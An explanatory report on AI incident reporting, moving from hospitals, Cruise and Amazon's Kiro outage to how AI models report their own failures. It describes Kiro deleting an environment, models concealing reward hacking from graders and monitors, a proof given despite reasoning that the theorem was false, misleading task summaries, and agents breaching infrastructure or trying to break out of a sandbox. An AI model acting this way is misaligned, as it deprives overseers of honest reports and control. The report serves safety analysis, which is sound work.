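Laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to report incidents, but many AI failures first appear at a hospital, retailer or other organization that uses the model, and the developer may never hear about them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that this is a particular problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't monitor them, and argues that incident reporting should span the whole supply chain.

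Unlike an engineer reading test logs, a nurse at a hospital that deploys AI may not know that an AI system produced an alert or recommendation. If the nurse acts on bad advice, the mistake looks like the nurse's own. The cause may lie in the supplier's training data, which the hospital can't inspect, and the contract may limit what the hospital can show anyone else.

### From a hospital ward to the regulator

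Suppose a patient goes to an emergency department after a fall. Software that looks for fractures marks the X-ray as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the patient goes home. A week later the patient is still in pain, and another doctor finds a fracture on the original image.

A doctor reporting a missed fracture has to realize that software played a part. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* warns that frontline staff may not know when AI is influencing care. If the doctor reports only a "missed fracture", the hospital has a record of a radiologist's error and no reason to examine the software. The radiologist knows about the software but may worry that mentioning it will sound like an excuse.

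If the radiologist had spotted the fracture and overruled the software, there might have been no report. Rebecca Jones directs data research at the Patient Safety Authority, a Pennsylvania state agency that collects reports but does not regulate hospitals. In Patient Safety Beat's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, she asks whether it should count as an event when a clinician disregards an inappropriate recommendation. She suggests that clinicians may see this as a normal part of working with AI. If they don't report it, though, the next radiologist might trust the same software.

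If a report reaches the hospital's safety team, the team has to identify the AI product and version involved. Many hospitals have no consistent way to do this, according to Healthcare Innovation, so if the same software missed three fractures, the team could mistake them for unrelated mistakes by radiologists.

One report can reveal a much wider failure if someone follows it up. The Patient Safety Authority (2025) describes a nurse who noticed that her pager was not receiving a patient's heart alarms. She tested her colleagues' pagers, and the problem turned out to affect the whole hospital, although no other unit had noticed. The pagers did not use AI, but an AI tool that many wards share can likewise fail in all of them at once.

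The vendor then has to decide whether its product malfunctioned. It can fairly reply that no software finds every fracture, so one miss proves little. The hospital may be unable to check whether the product malfunctioned. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of software that writes up medical consultations, found that proprietary models make independent safety checks difficult. The hospital may still get a better answer than the patient would, because Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organizations harmed by AI receive more substantive responses than individual users do.

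The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as devices. Manufacturers must tell it about deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions alone, and individual clinicians may choose whether to report. The FDA's rules list user error among the reportable causes, so a manufacturer must report a serious injury even if a radiologist should have caught the AI's mistake.

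| Who has the information | What they have to decide | Why the report may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether AI was involved and the event is worth reporting | The error looks human, or someone caught it in time |
| Hospital safety team | Which product and version was involved | Nothing links the event to a particular system |
| Vendor | Whether the product malfunctioned | One error may be within the product's normal error rate |
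| Regulator | Whether several reports share a cause | The reports lack dates, locations or details of the AI |

### What patient-safety and device records miss

Pennsylvania should be a good place to look for AI near misses because it requires hospitals to report events even if they cause no serious harm. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) counted 326,672 reports in 2025, 96% of which described events without serious harm.

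Yet few of the state's reports attribute a problem to AI. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) explored a limited sample of reports that involved AI. In most, AI had detected or helped to prevent a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. In a few, it had contributed to the problem. One new program sent staff so many notifications that they reportedly took longer to spot an urgent finding.

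AI may prevent more errors than it causes in these hospitals, but the way people write reports could produce the same pattern. A reporter has to mention the software to explain how it caught a radiologist's mistake, but can leave it out when the radiologist and the software both miss a fracture. The Patient Safety Authority acknowledges it may overlook events if reporters don't write "AI" or name the product, and it now asks them to do both.

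The FDA's records have different gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, so these products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

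Reports on AI devices also omit basic facts more often than reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Location matters because an AI tool that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients. Manufacturers sometimes asked for more detail and got no reply.

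The event categories can mislead too. Both events recorded as deaths involved the glucose monitor, but the relatives who called the company had not linked the deaths to the device. In another case, a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the false result to an analyst's mistake rather than the software. Babic and colleagues consider this over-reporting. But the patient received a wrong result either way, and leaving such cases out of the database would hide which products people find hard to use correctly.

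Some AI failures can't be detected from a single case. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The tool has produced 70 false alarms, while a well-calibrated one would produce about 20. A doctor who sees one of the 70 can't tell whether it was one of the expected errors. Even if every doctor is willing to report, the hospital will find this failure only by comparing predictions with outcomes across many patients.

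ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, expanded its reporting network in August 2026 to cover errors and near misses involving AI. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, writes that health care lacks its own central system for tracking wrong AI outputs or measuring how often they reach patients. Without such a measure, a lack of reports from a hospital is weak evidence that few errors are reaching its patients.

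### Are clinicians willing to report AI errors?

There is little direct evidence on failure reporting in organizations that deploy AI. In *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026) surveyed 109 people in one Romanian medical network, including clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff. They tested what participants knew about responsibility for AI errors, then asked how confident they felt about explaining, documenting and reporting such errors.

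Participants answered an average of 11.6 of the 20 knowledge questions correctly, and only about a quarter said they were familiar with the EU's AI Act. Those who scored higher tended to be more confident about disclosing an error, with a correlation of 0.49, or 0.41 after adjusting for people's jobs. This is consistent with the idea that confusion over who is responsible discourages reports, but people who feel confident about reporting may also be more likely to learn the rules. The survey also didn't measure whether anyone had filed a report.

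*Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey in Wales, found that health workers wanted to know how far they would be liable for an AI system's mistakes. Some respondents also worried that clinicians would blame AI for their own errors. A hospital that wants honest reports has to address both concerns.

### Confidential reporting between hospitals

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends that hospitals record AI-related harm and near misses in their existing incident systems and then send "blinded" reports, which conceal the identities of the patient and the hospital, to an independent body that can look for patterns and share them.

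This resembles NASA's system for pilots, but mainly protects the hospital. The manager who handles an internal report may still be able to identify the clinician who filed it, so the local error climate matters as much as before. Blinding can also remove useful evidence. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes that each report include the product and version, the clinical setting, the AI's output, what the user did next and, if possible, how often people use the system. A report can include most of this without identifying the hospital, unless only one or two hospitals use the product.

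The guidance also advises hospitals to agree with vendors on who will monitor a tool and how to report problems. It suggests that contracts on data use could cover rights to the model's outputs and to data on its local performance. These rights are worth settling before the hospital buys the tool, because if the vendor controls the data, the hospital may need the vendor's permission to warn other hospitals when the vendor has most reason to refuse.

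### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, built and operated its driverless taxis, so it did not have to wait for a supplier. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's staff tried to play the full video, relying on it to show what had happened. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). California suspended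 the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise paid for, concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But in a November 2024 settlement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator.

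These penalties total about $2.1 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the $478 million restructuring cost that General Motors reported for Cruise. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing its permits and regulators' trust probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

At OpenAI, the first warnings about escaping agents apparently did not reach the leaders who needed them. At Cruise, the crucial fact spread widely inside the company within a day, but staff failed when they had to tell outsiders. Sharing bad news freely among employees would not have been enough to prevent that failure.

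NHTSA has since relaxed its rules on reporting crashes that involve automated driving. In June 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and it stopped requiring reports of some driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. A longer deadline can make first reports more accurate, but it would not have solved the problem at Cruise, where staff already knew what they were leaving out.

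### Amazon's dispute over tool error and user error

In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs failed in one region. According to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours.

Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, which made it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

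Both accounts could be accurate. The permissions explain how Kiro could have deleted the environment, but not why it would have. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the permissions. Amazon also began requiring peer review for access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution under either account.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. An internal briefing note listed new uses of generative AI among the contributing factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026). They may have deleted it to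 conceal AI's role, or to correct the document if closer investigation had ruled AI out.

Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", saying its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. That is hard to accept as a full description, because although the wiki was out of date and the engineer could have checked it, the tool still gave bad advice, which is an AI failure in the sense used here.

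The public record is inconclusive. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) lists the outages as an AI incident and says they affected Amazon's cloud services, which Amazon denies. The entry's summary is AI-generated.

### How attribution affects later reports

An engineer who has seen a colleague's outage classified as "user error" after an AI tool gave bad advice may expect a similar report to be treated as an admission of fault. In the earlier model of the decision to report, this raises the expected punishment. If the company always blamed the tool, engineers would have less to fear from reporting, but a careless engineer could escape responsibility by mentioning that AI was involved. In a just culture, the company would ask whether a competent colleague would have trusted the same advice.

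Attribution also affects what a company learns from its statistics. Amazon said it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company provided no data for an independent check. Suppose engineers make 10,000 changes with AI, which cause 30 outages, and 10,000 without it, which cause 20. If reviewers classify 20 of the 30 AI-assisted outages as user error and count them with the non-AI outages, the totals become 10 and 40. AI-assisted changes then appear to cause a quarter as many outages as the other changes, although they actually caused 50% more.

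The company can avoid this by keeping its record of whether someone used an AI tool separate from its judgement about the cause. For the outage at Amazon's store, it would record that the wiki was outdated, the tool repeated the wiki's advice, the engineer followed that advice and the system let the damage spread. Each has its own fix, and the engineer could report all four without first deciding who was to blame.

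## What AI models report about their own failures

An AI agent that takes part in a failure usually leaves its own account of what happened. It writes out its reasoning as it works and often ends with a summary for the person who assigned the task. If nobody was watching, these texts may be the first record of the failure. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An engineer who hands an afternoon's work to an agent may well read only the summary.

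Through training, developers influence what models report about their own failures. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Changing what earns a high score is one of the main ways a developer can respond to a failure. If admitting a failure lowers the score, training may reduce admissions without reducing failures.

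### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) quotes an example that Anthropic published in May 2025. Claude Opus 4 was asked to prove a complex theorem and concluded in its reasoning that the theorem could not be true. It then gave a plausible-looking proof without mentioning this conclusion. Someone who read only the answer would have had to find the flaw in the proof to notice a problem that was obvious from the reasoning.

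Some agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to hide from the automated grader that they had cheated, but they were very explicit about this in their reasoning, according to OpenAI. The company found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. METR and Redwood Research could therefore use the agents' own words to work out why they had joined the attack.

*Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misdescribe their work in the final summary without having planned to in their reasoning. The reasoning just before the summary typically contains nothing more revealing than "Let me summarize what I've done." A monitor that searches the reasoning for an intention to deceive would find none, so someone still has to compare the summary with the work.

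### Penalties on written reasoning

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score through a shortcut the developer did not intend, such as looking up the answer to a test. These shortcuts often appear in a model's reasoning, so a developer might be tempted to lower the score whenever a monitor finds one there.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task fails and scores 0, a shortcut scores 10, and the penalty for reasoning that mentions a shortcut is 15.

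| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt and fails | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | −5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 10 |

The penalty makes an honest failure score higher than an openly discussed shortcut, as the developer wanted. But a silent shortcut still scores highest, and a larger penalty would not change that. Training can reinforce only what a model does, so the result depends partly on how often the model already takes shortcuts silently.

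In the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers tested penalizing models when their reasoning revealed cheating. They first showed that a monitor that read a model's reasoning detected reward hacking in coding tasks far better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. The monitor worked even when it was weaker than the model it was reading. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training score. With light pressure, the agents became more capable and better behaved. With too much pressure, they kept cheating at a significant rate but hid their intentions in their reasoning.

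Google reported a similar effect from an accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, which would look like a great improvement if taken alone.

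Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts increased in line with those features, the model took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Share not mentioned | 11.2% | 36.4% |
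| Shortcuts not mentioned | about 11 | about 46 |
| Shortcuts mentioned | about 89 | about 80 |

On this estimate, shortcuts the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only a tenth. The 61% fall is much larger, probably because it measures words instead of shortcuts. The model may have mentioned each shortcut more briefly, or written less about shortcuts it considered and rejected. An executive who relied on the word count would make the same mistake as one who ranks teams by how few errors they report.

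Unlike most of the hospital studies, Google's had a comparison. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned reward hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run. It is weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in a bigger model or a longer run.

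Anthropic has made related mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the reward function, which calculates scores during training. The error went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after noticing it. A response focused on learning from that earlier error might have led engineers to the larger one.

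Letting graders see a model's reasoning during training does not always do the damage seen in Google's run. OpenAI found that its graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful to monitors. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The results may differ because a grader can see a model's reasoning without marking it down for mentioning a shortcut, whereas Google's penalty was aimed at shortcuts. The strength of the pressure probably matters too, as it did in OpenAI's 2025 experiments.

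Google says it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and gives the accident as an example of why. A grader can still mark down a shortcut that is visible in the finished work, much as the FAA can act on a violation without using the pilot's report to NASA. If the reasoning is the only evidence of a shortcut, engineers can use it to find and fix the weakness in the task that made the shortcut work.

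### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early training method that directly rewards a model for admitting when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. After the model answers, the developer asks it for a second text, called a *confession*, about whether its answer followed the instructions.

The model's answer and its confession get separate scores. The confession is graded only on honesty and cannot change the answer's score. Suppose a model scores 10 by cheating on a coding task. If it admitted this in the answer, an ordinary grader might take the 10 away. With a separate confession, the model keeps the 10 and earns a further reward for the admission, so training no longer discourages admitting the cheating.

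Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare a model's confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which it can turn itself in. They point out that, unlike someone using a real tip line, the model keeps what it gained from the bad behaviour. They expect this to produce honest confessions because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a lie that survives scrutiny.

In the earlier model of an employee's decision, this is like removing the punishment for a report and adding a bonus. Like full immunity for companies, it leaves an incentive to cheat, because a model that cheats and confesses scores higher than one that makes an honest attempt and fails. Engineers can learn from the confession that something went wrong, but they need other measures to make it happen less often.

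OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write confessions, as *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* recounts. The researchers then tested it on four kinds of failure:

- inventing facts
- ignoring instructions
- pursuing a hidden aim
- reward hacking.

The model often confessed to something it had concealed in its answer. OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

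That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of failures it didn't confess to depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its failures (4.4 divided by 50). If it misbehaved in a fifth of them, the share was 22%. The confessions became only modestly more honest with training, which suggests that much of their honesty came from asking a separate question and not from the new reward.

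VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* reports that the method tends to miss failures in which a model invents a fact and treats it as true. The most common reason for a missed confession was confusion, often caused by ambiguous instructions, rather than an attempt to deceive. Removing the penalty for reporting does not help with such failures, just as it did not help with the injuries that hospital staff did not recognize as harm.

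A more worrying limitation is that the honesty of confessions may become harder to judge as models take on harder work. A grader can easily check a confession that points to the line of code where the model cheated, but a report that nothing is wrong is much harder to check. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that checking such a report can be as hard as checking the original work, in which case the grader may reward a false report as readily as a true one. The critique accepts that honesty is probably the easiest course for today's models, but doubts that this will last.

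### Agents with no accepted way to give up

A model can also report that it cannot do a task. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, the agents had no accepted way to report this. The tests used ExploitGym, whose creators had warned that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, according to OpenAI.

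The difference is larger than those percentages may suggest. For every 100 tasks discussed, 93 came from the 198 unsolved tasks and seven came from the other 700. The ratio between the two rates is

$$\frac{93/198}{7/700} \approx 47$$

A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on any task, and that those using more reasoning were more likely to join the board. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

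In an earlier case from training, reporting a problem could have led to a quick fix. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. A person would probably have told a colleague that the links did not work, and the colleague could have fixed the task in minutes. The agent instead kept trying for a long time and attempted to break through the server that separated it from the internet. The first note on the message board, four days later, also came from an agent that lacked a file.

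Training sometimes rewarded this persistence. In one task, an agent had to set the time of a social media post, but the interface it was supposed to use had no way to do this. The agent changed the time by taking control of parts of the system it was not meant to touch, and received a positive reward. If it had reported the missing feature instead, OpenAI would have learned that the task was broken.

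Giving agents a way to stop might not have been enough at Hugging Face. Days before the attack ended, many had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra work could not have improved their scores. These agents lacked an acceptable way to report that they had the answer but had cheated to get it.

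The figures also don't isolate the effect of giving agents no way to declare a task impossible. Unsolved tasks keep agents working longer, which gives them more time to find the message board whether or not they are allowed to stop. Some agents did walk away, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI later found that using its normal ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test, but that changed several conditions at once. A better test would let randomly chosen agents declare a task impossible and keep everything else the same.

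OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If a grader rewarded stopping on any task, a model could score higher by abandoning some tasks that it could have solved. For example, if a solved task scored 1 and stopping scored 0.3, a model that maximized its score would stop whenever its chance of success was below 30%. To reward stopping only when a task was truly broken, the developer would need to know which tasks were broken. A developer could plant some impossible tasks for this purpose, but as with planted errors, good results on them would not guarantee that the model would report the next missing file.

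### How far the comparison with employees goes

An engineer may stay silent about a failure for fear of losing a job. The evidence on AI models can be explained without assuming that they feel fear or anything else. Training makes some behaviours more common and others rarer, so it can make silence about failures more common even if the model never weighs the consequences of admitting one. The inequality used earlier for employees can still help predict which behaviour a set of rewards favours, but it does not describe what happens inside the model.

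It is also uncertain whether a model that writes a misleading summary intends to mislead. *Why do models task game* found that models that cheat more often on long tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that does not exist. Some models may have a general tendency to produce whatever looks plausible, or their developers may have contributed to both behaviors, for example by giving honesty a low priority in training. On either explanation, a misleading summary need not be a cover-up, and reassuring the model that it is safe to speak would not address the cause.

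The comparison with human workplaces fits the developer better than it fits the model. A developer that penalizes a model for admitting failures can mistake fewer reports for progress, just as a manager who punishes bad news can. But the developer has a much better chance of discovering the mistake. Unlike a hospital studying its nurses, it can train two copies of a model with different rewards, give them the same tasks, and compare what each one reported with what it did.
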